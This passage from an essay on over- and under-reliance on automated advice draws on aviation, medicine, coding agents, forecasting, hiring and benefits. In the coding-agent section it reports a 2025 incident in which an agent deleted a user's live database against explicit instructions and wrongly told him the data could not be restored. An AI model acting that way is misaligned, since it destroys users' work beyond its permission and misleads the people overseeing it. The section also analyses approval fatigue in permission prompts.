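Air traffic controllers also receive warnings about possible conflicts, often well before the aircraft come close. In *Trustworthy AI*, Procter and Rouncefield (2025) describe how controllers deal with these warnings, based on observation in two UK operations rooms and discussions with 12 controllers. One controller said that at least half the conflicts shown by a tool "were never conflicts" and that the skill lay in weeding them out. Another considered 90% of a tool's behaviour "spot on" but had learned where to be careful.

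Air traffic controllers and pilots both face the risk of a mid-air collision, but under different conditions. A controller who dismisses an early warning can keep watching the two aircraft and step in later. If the controller forgets them, a short-term conflict alert and then TCAS may still prevent a collision. Controllers can also learn from colleagues which situations produce spurious warnings, whereas a pilot may receive too few resolution advisories to learn anything similar.

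Later safeguards can make it tolerable for operators to reject an early warning, but those safeguards can quickly be lost. On the night of the 2002 Überlingen mid-air collision, the visual alert was switched off, the phones were down and one controller was doing several jobs, so a conflict that would normally have met several safeguards reached the last one. An organisation that lets operators reject early warnings therefore needs to know which later safeguards are working at the time.

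### Medication alerts

When a doctor orders a drug electronically, hospital software checks the order against the patient's record. It may warn that the dose is too high, that the patient has an allergy or that two drugs interact. The doctor can usually override the alert.

In *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), Felisberto and colleagues pooled earlier studies and estimated that clinicians overrode about 90% of drug interaction alerts. Many of these overrides are sensible because the alert correctly identifies an interaction but doesn't justify changing the prescription. The patient may already have taken both drugs safely for years, or the doctor may plan to monitor the effects with blood tests.

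Poly and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, found that the share of alert overrides that were appropriate ranged from 29% to 100% across studies. The share depends on the type of alert and the standard that reviewers apply, so no single percentage describes medicine as a whole.

In *Prospective evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support over-rides in the intensive care unit*, Wong and colleagues (2018) reviewed 2,448 overrides and judged 82% of them appropriate. Actual or potential harm from a drug followed about 2.7 of every 100 appropriate overrides and 16.5 of every 100 inappropriate ones. The inappropriate overrides were less than a fifth of the total but, on these figures, accounted for more than half of the harm. A hospital that tracked only its override rate would learn little about these inappropriate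 overrides.

In a 2013 case at a San Francisco hospital, described in Robert Wachter's *The Digital Doctor* (2015), such an override got past every later check. A doctor meant to order one 160-milligram antibiotic tablet for a 16-year-old boy, but the software was set to milligrams per kilogram of body weight, so the order came to 38½ tablets. The doctor and a pharmacist both dismissed overdose alerts, and a robot packed the tablets as ordered. The nurse thought the number strange, but the bar-code scanner confirmed that it matched the order. The boy took all the tablets and had a seizure, but he survived.

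This hospital's other safeguards looked good on paper, but none of them provided a fresh judgement of whether the order made sense. The pharmacist was as used to unhelpful alerts as the doctor, and the robot and scanner checked only whether the tablets matched the order.

Hospitals could copy aviation and require doctors to obey automated recommendations. Strom and colleagues tested something close to this in *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert to Prevent a Drug Interaction* (2010), using an alert that made it difficult to prescribe the blood thinner warfarin together with a particular antibiotic. Doctors dropped the order after 57% of these alerts, compared with 14% in the control group, but the researchers stopped the trial early because four patients had waited too long for a drug they needed.

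Prescribing differs from flying partly because a doctor often has information that the software lacks, such as how the patient reacted to the drug last time, while a pilot seldom knows more than TCAS about the other aircraft's height. Refusing to prescribe can also be dangerous, because an untreated infection can kill. A short explanation can help if it gives the doctor something to check, such as the blood test result that triggered the alert. A compulsory stop makes more sense for a dose that no patient should ever receive.

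### Outputs that propose a dangerous action

The outputs discussed so far have mostly been warnings, and rejecting a correct warning leaves the danger in place. Other outputs recommend or permit an action that is itself dangerous. Rejecting one of these usually means waiting, while accepting it may do irreversible harm.

In gallbladder surgery, for example, surgeons must cut the small duct that leads from the gallbladder without cutting the main bile duct, which can look similar. *Artificial Intelligence for Intraoperative Guidance* (Madani et al., 2022) describes software trained to mark safe and dangerous areas on video of the operation. A surgeon who doubts a correct "safe" marking can expose more tissue, take an X-ray of the ducts or ask a colleague, which makes the operation longer. If the software wrongly marks the main duct as safe and the surgeon cuts it, the patient may suffer for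 life.

The threshold for accepting "safe to cut" is therefore higher than for accepting "danger", so a persuasive display is riskier when it shows "safe to cut". A display that wrongly persuades a surgeon to stop does little harm, unless the patient is bleeding and delay is also dangerous.

Military targeting usually has the same structure. An officer who rejects a correctly identified target can often gather more intelligence and strike later, but cannot undo a strike on the wrong building. In 2026, during the US-Israeli war on Iran, a strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials, including Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir, whose Maven system helped the military strike targets in the war, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault,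 according to Outlook India.

Waiting can be dangerous in war. In March 2003 a US Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members, after its software classified the aircraft as an incoming missile. If the classification had been right, holding fire could have killed the soldiers at the battery. The UK Ministry of Defence (2004), in *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710*, found that the soldiers had about a minute to decide and had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. It also found that the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft if they had waited, because its flight path was changing. Even a few more seconds could have helped, but the soldiers had no way to know that.

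### How rules draw the line

US law exempts some software that advises health professionals from regulation as a medical device, provided that they can independently review the basis for each recommendation and need not rely primarily on it. Software that analyses medical images doesn't qualify, however well its recommendations are explained. The Food and Drug Administration set out how it interprets the exemption in *Clinical Decision Support Software*, which it finalised in 2022 and revised in January 2026.

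In the 2022 version, the FDA also reasoned that people are more likely to over-rely on software when they must act urgently, because they have too little time to consider other information. An alarm for stroke or sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, therefore counted as a device. Such alarms are allowed, but their makers must satisfy the regulator that they are safe and effective, since the clinician can't be expected to catch the errors.

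This division of labour is sensible, but the test is whether clinicians *can* review the basis for a recommendation, and many may not do so. Even those who do may miss the error, as happened when doctors saw accurate explanations of wrong X-ray diagnoses.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) distinguishes between explanations for developers, for people using a system during operations and for people reviewing it afterwards, according to *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque, 2025). A detailed record of a model's calculations may help an investigator after an incident but be useless to a pilot during it.

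In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, EASA asks applicants to work out which outputs need an explanation, how detailed it should be and when the user should see it, given how urgent the situation is. This would allow a system to give an urgent instruction first and the reasons later. The guidance is not legally binding, but in November 2025 EASA proposed more detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation as a step towards formal rules.

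Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it in a safe state. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which in the Act includes over-reliance on the system's output.

The Act originally applied these duties to most high-risk systems from August 2026, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. The Act excludes systems used only for military purposes, and Article 14 does not apply directly to aircraft, which remain under aviation law.

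Article 14 of the EU AI Act suits outputs that propose a dangerous action, where the power to refuse is the main protection. It mentions the danger of over-reliance but not of under-reliance. The provider of a hospital alarm that is usually right could satisfy the wording on automation bias by encouraging staff to doubt the alarm, and more patients might die because staff dismissed correct alarms. The Act's requirements on risk management and accuracy could still oblige the provider to address that danger, but only if somebody measures how often staff reject correct alarms.

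## Other work and the rejection of correct outputs

In most office work, someone who rejects a correct output can do the task without it. A programmer who dismisses a good line of code types another one, and a shop manager who ignores a suggested order places the usual order. The loss from rejecting a correct output (*R*) is the difference between the system's result and the person's own, plus the time spent considering the output. If the person is good at the task, this loss may be a few minutes.

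Judged by the five questions about a rejected output, rejecting a correct one is usually tolerable in work that isn't safety-critical, because there is time to try again and somebody can repair the loss. But a small loss can recur thousands of times, or fall on someone who had no say in the decision. Accepting an incorrect output can also cause serious losses, even in office work.

### Suggested lines of code

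Programmers reject most of the code that AI assistants suggest. *Experience with GitHub Copilot for Developer Productivity at Zoominfo* (Bakal and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers at one company accepted 33% of Copilot's suggestions and 20% of the lines it suggested. In the trial described in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), 16 experienced developers accepted less than 44% of what the AI generated.

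These rates don't measure how many rejected suggestions were correct, and code can work without being what the programmer wanted. But a low acceptance rate may well be sensible. Suppose a hidden bug takes an hour to find and fix, while writing the code by hand takes two minutes. The acceptance threshold is 60/(60 + 2), or about 97%, so a suggestion that is 90% likely to be right isn't worth accepting unread.

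Developers may spend several minutes prompting, waiting and testing before they reject a suggestion with one click. Those in the trial spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output, and took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI than on tasks where they couldn't. Rejected suggestions probably explain only part of the delay, and the trial used tools from early 2025, which were much weaker than current ones.

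### Requests from coding agents

Many programmers now give whole tasks to agents, which edit files and run commands by themselves. An agent can ask for permission before it runs a command. Refusing a safe command does little harm, because the user can suggest another way or type the command by hand, whereas approving a harmful one may delete data that nobody has backed up.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so that figure alone isn't evidence of over-reliance. Hyrax, a software site, relays the results of a more direct test, in which people reviewed 1,053 dangerous commands and blocked 143 (13.6%). They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands.

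Constant requests may cause some of this. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention. This resembles the cry wolf effect, with harmless prompts in place of false alarms.

Suppose one command in 1,000 would destroy a week's work, or 2,400 minutes, and refusing a safe command wastes one minute. The acceptance threshold is then 2,400/2,401, or about 99.96%. A command that is 99.9% likely to be safe is below that threshold, so a user who couldn't check it would do better to refuse. Approving every command unread loses an average of 2.4 minutes per command. A review that catches 13.6% of the dangerous commands saves about 20 seconds per command, and one that catches 5% saves about 7 seconds. A tired user's review may therefore take more time than it saves, even though the danger justifies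 a much better check.

Users reject the agent's plans far more often, 39% of the time. Hyrax infers that developers read plans carefully and approve individual commands by reflex. That is plausible, but a plan also contains more to disagree with, and users normally send plans back for changes when working with an agent.

A deletion is final only if no backup can restore the data. In July 2025 an agent from the company Replit deleted the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin's live database after he had told it to change nothing. Its messages said he couldn't restore the data, but he reported that a rollback worked. Nobody had approved the deletion, so a careful reviewer would have had no chance to refuse it.

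### Forecasts and stock orders

Companies use software to forecast sales and suggest how much stock to order, and managers often change the figures. A forecast is almost never exactly right, so under-reliance here means changing the system's figure to one that turns out worse.

*Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) compared more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies with actual sales. Managers' changes to the forecasts improved accuracy on average in three of the companies. Large changes tended to help most, while small ones often made forecasts worse. Upward changes were much less likely to help than downward ones and more often went in the wrong direction, which suggests that managers were too optimistic.

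A large change probably has a definite reason that is missing from the software's data, such as a promotion or the loss of a big customer. A small change may be little more than tinkering, and it takes up the manager's time even when it does no harm.

In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override Data-Driven Decision-Making Tools*, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) measured how overrides affected profitability at a car parts retailer. Letting merchants override the system lowered profitability by 5.77% on average. It raised profitability for products whose sales were still growing and lowered it for mature and declining ones. A merchant's knowledge of the market is worth more when a product is new, because the system has little sales history to learn from. For an old product, the sales record already contains most of what the merchant knows.

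Managers may also be accounting for work that the system leaves out. In *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment* (2010), van Donselaar and colleagues found that supermarket managers regularly moved orders from busy days to quieter ones. The software based orders on stock and demand, but the managers also had to find people to fill the shelves. Someone who judged their orders by stock levels alone would count some sensible overrides as errors.

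None of these decisions matters much by itself, so the losses are easy to overlook. If the managers of 200 shops each make ten needless changes a day and each change loses $3, the chain loses about $2.2 million a year, but no single manager would notice a loss of $30 a day. A company can find such losses only by keeping the system's original figure and comparing it and the manager's figure with what customers bought.

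### When the system knows more than the team

Rejecting a recommendation in favour of one's own judgement does little harm only if that judgement is good. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied people whose first answers were wrong more often than the AI's. Twenty-three experienced quiz players formed nine teams and competed over 24 games, choosing AI teammates from 16 agents. On the bonus questions, a team agreed on an answer, saw the answers of two AI agents with confidence scores and explanations, then gave a final answer. Each correct answer earned ten points, so rejecting a correct suggestion lost a team as many points as giving up a correct answer for a wrong one.

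The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, a randomly chosen AI teammate's answers 59.4%, and the teams' final answers 81.7%. When a team began with a wrong answer and the AI offered a correct one, the team failed to adopt it 3.9% of the time. The AI misled teams in 1.7% of the cases where their first answer was right.

The two percentages have different bases, but the accuracy figures can be used to convert them roughly into counts per 1,000 questions. A team would start with the right answer on about 428 questions and be misled on about seven of those. On about 384 others, it would start with a wrong answer while at least one AI had the right one, and it would fail to use the right answer on about 15 of those. Both errors were rare, but under-reliance was about twice as common as over-reliance.

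The teams may have done so well partly because they often didn't have to abandon an answer they trusted. In about half of cases, they had no first answer or weren't confident in it, and they then adopted an AI answer 96.3% of the time. They also improved with practice, becoming much better over the tournament at picking the right AI agent when the two disagreed.

Teams did much worse when one AI agreed with their mistake, failing to adopt a correct alternative 64.5% of the time. Gor and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. But the players had some reason to stay with the majority, even though it was wrong in these cases. Agreement between two of three sources is some evidence, and relying on the confidence scores to settle a disagreement worked barely better than chance.

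The explanations influenced players partly for the wrong reasons. Players tended to choose answers whose explanations quoted the question or resembled its wording, but an explanation that showed an understanding of the question was a better sign that the answer was correct. Players also tended to choose answers whose explanations cited specific clues, and those answers were more likely to be correct. Teams abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when explanations cited such clues. These findings are correlations because the explanations were not randomly assigned.

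Teams could also reject an AI teammate's future answers by muting it for the rest of the game. They could do this on the faster "tossup" questions, where any player or AI could interrupt with an answer. One team muted its AI after it answered "Willy Wonka" to a question about depictions of Christ. Eight of the nine teams scored more points by muting than they would have by leaving the AI on. The ninth, a strong team, muted too readily and lost points that the AI would have won.

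### Two kinds of rejection in an innovation contest

When a system advises rejecting something, rejecting the advice is especially easy to confuse with rejecting the thing itself. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment on such advice. MIT Solve, an organisation that funds social enterprises, had received 531 proposals for a health challenge. The researchers picked 48 at random, and 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions about whether a proposal should go on to the next round.

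An evaluator who follows the advice "fail" accepts the output and rejects the proposal. One who passes the proposal anyway rejects the output.

| Advice | Proposal | Evaluator follows the advice | Evaluator overrules the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Good | Right decision | Good proposal lost (under-reliance) |
| Pass | Weak | Reviewer's time wasted (over-reliance) | Right decision |
| Fail | Weak | Right decision | Reviewer's time wasted (under-reliance) |
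| Fail | Good | Good proposal lost (over-reliance) | Right decision |

If losing a good proposal is nine times as bad as wasting a reviewer's time, the acceptance thresholds are 10% for "pass" and 90% for "fail", the same as for alerts and silence in the earlier nine-to-one example. Rejecting correct advice to fail a proposal is therefore a fairly minor mistake, but MIT Solve couldn't send everything on, because it received over 2,200 applications in 2024 and wanted to remove about half of them at this stage.

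According to an earlier version of the paper, *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, the evaluators were 72 people connected with MIT Solve, whom the researchers counted as experts, and 156 students and recent graduates. The advice came from the language model GPT-4, which assessed each proposal on five criteria. MIT Solve regarded three of these as objective, such as whether a prototype existed, and two as subjective, such as whether the proposal was good enough to deserve a reviewer's time. GPT-4 recommended passing 20 of the 48 proposals.

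Each evaluator worked under two of three conditions: no advice, advice alone, or advice with a short written rationale. A timer limited evaluators to two and a half minutes per proposal.

| | No advice | Advice only | Advice and rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with GPT-4, all proposals | 54% | 73% | 75% |
| Agreed when GPT-4 said "pass" | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Agreed with "fail" on objective grounds | 59% | 82% | 79% |
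| Agreed with "fail" on subjective grounds | 24% | 44% | 56% |
| Proposals passed | 68% | 62% | 57% |

Advice alone accounted for most of the change. Adding rationales raised overall agreement by only two percentage points, but it had its largest effect, 12 points, where GPT-4 had failed a proposal on subjective grounds. Evaluators can check the application to see whether a prototype exists, but they have no similar way to check a judgment that a proposal isn't good enough. If that judgment is wrong, following it can mean rejecting a good proposal.

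Rationales didn't noticeably change how long evaluators took to decide, so evaluators who read them may have spent less time on the proposal itself. Expertise didn't make evaluators less likely to be swayed by a rationale for failing a proposal, since the effect was similar for people connected with MIT Solve and for the students.

The researchers had separate judges rate the proposals' quality. With either kind of AI help, the ratings differed more between the proposals that evaluators passed and those they failed. For innovativeness, the gap in average ratings was 0.15 points with no advice, 0.37 with advice alone and 0.31 with rationales. Adding rationales thus increased agreement with GPT-4 without improving the selection. According to the 2025 paper, rationales may also have led evaluators to reject more unconventional proposals with high potential.

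A later revision apparently makes a stronger claim. Wright's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (2026) reports that the revision compares evaluators' decisions with an expert panel's and finds that advice alone improved the decisions but advice with rationales did not. The rationales also substantially increased the number of proposals that evaluators wrongly rejected. This conflicts with the 2025 conclusion that evaluators did better with either kind of help than alone, so the result seems to depend on how quality is measured. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* reports that rationales also reduced the number of weak proposals that evaluators passed. A funder would need figures for both kinds of error to do the break-even calculation made earlier for the used-car display.

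Unusual proposals may have been at risk for two reasons. GPT-4 worked from examples of the previous year's decisions, which could be a poor guide to a proposal unlike any of them. Research cited in *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) also found that people tend to associate new ideas with impracticality, so a fluent argument against an odd proposal may confirm an existing doubt. The same paper points out that failures at the screening stage are invisible. Nobody sees what a rejected proposal would have become, whereas a weak one that passes will disappoint someone later.

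*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports a larger experiment on other decisions, which also found no benefit from persuasive writing. Written explanations, however persuasive, made no meaningful difference to accuracy compared with showing the AI's prediction alone. Exploratory analyses suggested that more persuasive explanations may have made people worse at telling correct predictions from incorrect ones.

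MIT Solve later used an AI tool in its screening. MIT Solve's *Did AI Get It Right?* says that the tool sorts applications into "Pass", "Fail" and "To Review", so it doesn't have to give a verdict on every application.

### Advice on questions with no right answer

A panel of experts gives a standard for judging proposals, but some professional choices have several defensible answers, so nobody can say whether a person who follows the system has over-relied on it. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, ran a trial of such choices in 2026. Fifty specialists in causal inference analysed a dataset with an AI coding agent and recommended whether to continue a policy. At each of several decisions, a coin flip determined which of two reasonable options the agent would favour.

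The analysts had little to lose by rejecting the agent's preference, since the other option was just as defensible. They followed it on 86% of the analytical decisions, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The randomly assigned preferences also predicted 82% of the final recommendations. When the researchers asked the analysts to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent.

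Following the agent on any one choice was reasonable. But thousands of analysts using the same agent would lean the same way, and their agreement could be mistaken for independent support for a policy. The trial didn't test this, but it suggests that people may seldom reject an output even when rejecting it is easy.

### Decisions about applicants

In hiring, lending and benefits, the operator usually loses little by rejecting a correct output, but the applicant can lose a great deal. Suppose a bank's system predicts that an applicant will repay a loan. Rejecting a correct prediction loses the bank $1,000 in profit, and accepting an incorrect one loses it $5,000. The bank should lend if the prediction is more than 5,000/6,000, or 83%, likely to be right. If wrongly refusing the loan also costs the applicant $4,000, counting that loss lowers the threshold to 50%. (Counting the harm that an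 unpayable debt does to a borrower would raise it again.)

A loan officer who follows the bank's threshold will turn down many people who would have repaid. The bank will see which loans go bad, but it can't tell which of the people it refused would have repaid, much as MIT Solve can't see what became of the proposals it turned down. An applicant may be able to try another bank, but that is little help if that bank uses the same system or credit record.

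The output can also be a warning against the applicant, and then accepting it is the dangerous choice. HBS AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* discusses a "high-risk" label caused by a gap in employment. A loan officer who knows that the applicant took time off to care for a relative has good reason to discount the label, but only after learning that the gap caused it. The article describes research by Alex Chan, who found that people undervalue such explanations, which would let them combine the system's assessment with their own knowledge.

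An explanation can also lead people to overrule a system more often without making their overrides more accurate. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues studied AI recommendations about people's occupations, a judgement that recruiting software may make. Participants overrode the AI 4.5 percentage points more often when its explanation highlighted gender than when it highlighted words relevant to the job, according to McCombs School of Business' *When Should Humans Override AI?*. They suspected bias, but those overrides were no more accurate than the others. A recruiter who rejects a correct recommendation because they suspect bias may harm the applicant they meant to protect.

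A better system does not guarantee better hiring decisions either. The HBS AI Institute also describes *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, an older field experiment in which Fabrizio Dell'Acqua asked 181 recruiters to assess job applications. Recruiters with a more accurate AI put in less effort and made less accurate assessments than those with a less accurate one. An employer with many good candidates may hardly notice the difference, but a candidate can lose a job because a recruiter stopped reading.

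Benefits offices can do even more harm, because a claimant often has nowhere else to go. Between 2013 and 2015, software called MiDAS helped Michigan accuse tens of thousands of people of unemployment fraud. The state demanded repayment with heavy penalties, and took money from some people's wages and tax refunds. It later reviewed the cases and found that 85% of about 40,000 accusations made by the software alone were wrong, as were 44% of about 22,600 in which staff played some part. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap doesn't measure how many errors the staff caught. But many accusations were false even when staff were involved.

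More doubt about the software might have protected these people, but, as with hospital alarms, doubt can also do harm. If the software correctly found a family eligible but a sceptical official refused the claim, the family could lose its home in the months it might take to win an appeal.

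## Designs that help operators tell correct outputs from incorrect ones

Making benefits officials more sceptical would lead them to accept fewer incorrect outputs but also to reject more correct ones. A design should therefore be judged by whether it improves discrimination (d′) or only shifts bias towards acceptance (c). A shift in bias can still be worthwhile if it reduces the more harmful kind of error, but an organisation can often achieve it more easily by telling operators to accept more outputs or fewer.

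### Confidence displays

Ice on an aircraft's wings and ice on its tail can call for opposite responses, so a pilot who mistakes one for the other may make the problem worse. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, gave 30 instructor pilots an automated aid for detecting and handling ice. Each pilot flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. Half the pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half also saw its current confidence level.

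Pilots who saw the changing confidence had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They also estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely and were more likely to reverse an initial response that wasn't working. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from recovering after a wrong choice rather than from choosing better at the start.

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports that many pilots using the display said they always disagreed with low-confidence advice, so they rejected it even when it was correct.

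An example shows how much harm this habit can do. Suppose a system gives 200 outputs. It displays high confidence for 100, of which 95 are correct, and low confidence for the other 100, of which 65 are correct. An operator with no other evidence accepts the high-confidence outputs and rejects the rest. The operator therefore accepts 59% of the correct outputs and 12.5% of the incorrect ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.4. Without the display, d′ would be zero.

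Yet the operator makes only 130 right decisions, and accepting everything would have given 160. Rejecting the unsure outputs pays only if the acceptance threshold is above 65%, which means that accepting an incorrect output must be about 1.9 times as bad as rejecting a correct one. Better discrimination can thus lead to worse decisions if the operator draws the line in the wrong place. (On the drone missions described earlier, confidence labels moved the line without improving accuracy overall.)

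### Graded alarms

A graded alarm sorts its alerts by how likely they are to be true. The operator might see a red light for a probable event and an amber one for a possible event.

*Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments* (Wiczorek and Manzey, 2014) compared a graded alarm with an ordinary one in a simulated chemical plant. Sixty participants did sums to order chemicals while an alarm system checked a container every eight seconds. They gained points for correct orders and lost points for repairing a good container or leaving a faulty one. Both systems gave alerts for 68 of every 100 containers. The graded system showed 52 of these alerts in amber and 16 in red, and 14 of the 16 red alerts were for containers that were actually faulty.

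The half of the participants who could not inspect the containers accepted about two-thirds of the alerts from the ordinary alarm. With the graded alarm, they accepted 99% of the red alerts and 31% of the amber ones, and made fewer wrong decisions.

The other participants could check an alert by opening a picture of the container. They made equally few wrong decisions with either alarm, but the graded one saved them time. They checked 92% of alerts with the ordinary alarm. With the graded alarm, they checked 92% of amber alerts but only 37% of red ones, or about 54 checks per 100 containers instead of 63. They also completed more orders correctly. But they accepted most red alerts unchecked, including perhaps one false alert per 100 containers.

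Alarm systems that distinguish more levels of likelihood may help further. In *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk found that people made fewer wrong decisions with a four-stage system than with a three-stage or binary one.

### Whether a second task explains the conflicting results

Other experiments have found no benefit from graded information. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, asked people whether images contained more blue dots or more orange ones. An aid that was right 93% of the time gave its answer alone or with an estimate of the strength of the evidence. People performed about equally well with both versions. Bartlett and McCarley (2019), in *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*, tried several other formats, including odds, confidence ratings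 and words, and again found little difference.

Participants in both studies used the aid badly, whatever its format. If a person and an aid make independent errors, the best possible combination of their judgments has a sensitivity of

d′ = √(d′₁² + d′₂²),

where d′₁ and d′₂ are the sensitivities of the person and the aid. Suppose the person is right 77% of the time alone, and neither has a bias towards one answer. The ideal combination with a 93% accurate aid would be right about 95% of the time. Settling every disagreement by tossing a coin would bring accuracy down to 85%. The people in the 2017 study came closest to the two least efficient of seven strategies that Bartlett and McCarley modelled.

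In this example, always accepting the aid's answer would capture most of the possible benefit, and fine-grained confidence could add at most two percentage points. People seem reluctant to always accept the answer. *Leaving money on the table* reports an experiment in which 127 people fell furthest short of the best strategy when the aid was most reliable and the task was hardest.

The results may conflict because graded alarms help people who have something else to do. The chemical plant participants had orders to fill, while those who judged dots had no other task. *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) describes a 1988 experiment by Sorkin and colleagues in which graded alarms helped only when a simultaneous tracking task was difficult. The experiment had only a few participants, although each did thousands of trials.

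A second task can't be the whole explanation. Wickens and Colcombe's student pilots also had a tracking task, but Bartlett and McCarley list that study among those that found no benefit from graded alerts. (Wiczorek and Manzey object that its alerts graded the distance between aircraft, not the likelihood of a conflict.) In the chemical plant, the graded alarm reduced wrong decisions about the containers themselves when participants couldn't inspect them. These participants had no evidence of their own, so the colour of the alert was valuable information, whereas people judging dots could always see the image.

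Graded alarms therefore seem to help operators who have no other evidence to judge by, and to save effort when checking takes time from other work. An operator who can see the evidence and has nothing else to do has less to gain.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

Cognitive forcing means arranging a task so that people have to think before they can follow advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) brought the idea to research on AI advice. In its experiment with 199 people, some had to make a decision before they saw the advice, some had to wait for it, and some had to ask for it. These three groups over-relied on the advice less than people who saw it with an explanation straight away, but they gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most.

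People may over-rely on AI less because they spot its errors better or because they are more attached to their own answers. Fogliato and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, studied 19 veterinary radiologists who read X-rays with help from AI. Those who had to record a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right. They were also less likely to ask a colleague when they disagreed with the AI. This looks like a shift in bias toward their own answers, which would increase under-reliance.

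The ten datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled suggest how much accuracy people can lose by holding on to their own answers. People switched to opposing advice 34% of the time when it was right and 20% when it was wrong, which implies a d′ of only about 0.4 and a c of about 0.6, a strong leaning towards rejection. In every 100 cases, people disagreed with the AI in about 34, of which the AI was right in about 21 and wrong in about 13. They settled between 17 and 18 of these disagreements correctly, and would have got 21 right by always taking the AI's answer. The data don't show that seeing the advice first would have helped, but a design that makes people hold on to their own answers more tightly could easily reduce accuracy further.

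Having operators decide before they see the system's output suits work in which accepting a wrong output is much worse than rejecting a correct one and operators do the task well without the system. It also takes time. A pilot with five seconds to follow a collision advisory can't write down a provisional answer first, and the rules require pilots to follow the advisory anyway.

### Systems that withhold advice

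A system can also withhold advice when it is likely to be wrong, which researchers call abstention. The operator then has fewer incorrect outputs to catch but must handle some cases alone.

Suppose the system in the confidence example abstains on the 100 low-confidence cases. The remaining advice is 95% correct, so the operator can accept all of it. Whether abstaining leads to more right decisions depends on how well the operator handles the other 100 cases alone. An operator who gets 80 of them right makes 175 right decisions out of 200, compared with 160 from accepting the system's advice on every case. An operator who gets only 60 right makes 155. If the cases that are hard for the system are also hard for people, abstention may remove help where people need it most.

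Abstaining on some decisions could also affect how people treat the advice an AI does give. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) tested this in an online experiment on personal finance, with 455 people in the final analysis. Each participant made eight decisions, such as choosing a credit card, and could revise each answer after seeing the AI's response. For some participants, the AI responded "No advice available" on two of the middle four decisions, while the others got advice every time. Everyone received advice on the last two decisions.

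| Advice accepted on the last two decisions | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| People who rated their financial skills highly | 38% | 53% |
| Other people | 73% | 68% |

The fall among the other participants was not statistically significant, but the effect of abstention differed significantly between the two groups. The effect depended on how skilled people thought they were, while their actual accuracy at the start made no detectable difference.

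Constant advice seems to have tired the self-rated experts. When their own first answer was wrong, their acceptance of advice fell from 57% to 41% over the session. With the abstaining system, it rose from 61% to 67%. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this to mental effort, because the self-rated experts found the task less demanding when the system sometimes abstained. But in their analysis, reported effort accounts for only about two of the 15 percentage points, so most of the effect remains unexplained.

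The experiment provides little evidence about whether people can tell correct advice from incorrect advice, because all the advice was correct. Self-rated experts who used the abstaining system gained more in final accuracy than other people, but they would probably also have accepted more wrong advice if there had been any. The system also withheld advice at random. In real use, abstention should make the remaining advice more accurate, which would give people a better reason to accept it.

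In monitoring work, a system also needs to show clearly when it can't assess a case, because operators would otherwise take its silence to mean that all is well.

### Support without a final recommendation

Cognitive forcing leaves people without help while they decide. In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) tried to give that help without proposing an answer. They studied diversions, in which pilots must choose another airport because of an emergency or a problem at their destination.

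Zhang and colleagues' continuous support system ran on a tablet throughout the flight. It listed nearby airports and highlighted possible problems, such as a wet runway or strong crosswind. In an emergency, it adjusted the highlights but never recommended where to land. They compared it with three other versions: one that recommended up to three airports in an emergency, one that combined continuous support with recommendations, and one that only listed the facts. Eight professional pilots used each version in a flight simulator.

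In the most revealing scenario, Hamburg airport had closed, and the versions with recommendations ranked Hanover first. Hanover was close and looked suitable, but many other flights would be diverting there, and the system didn't consider traffic. Zhang and colleagues counted pilots as over-reliant if they chose Hanover without thinking about the traffic.

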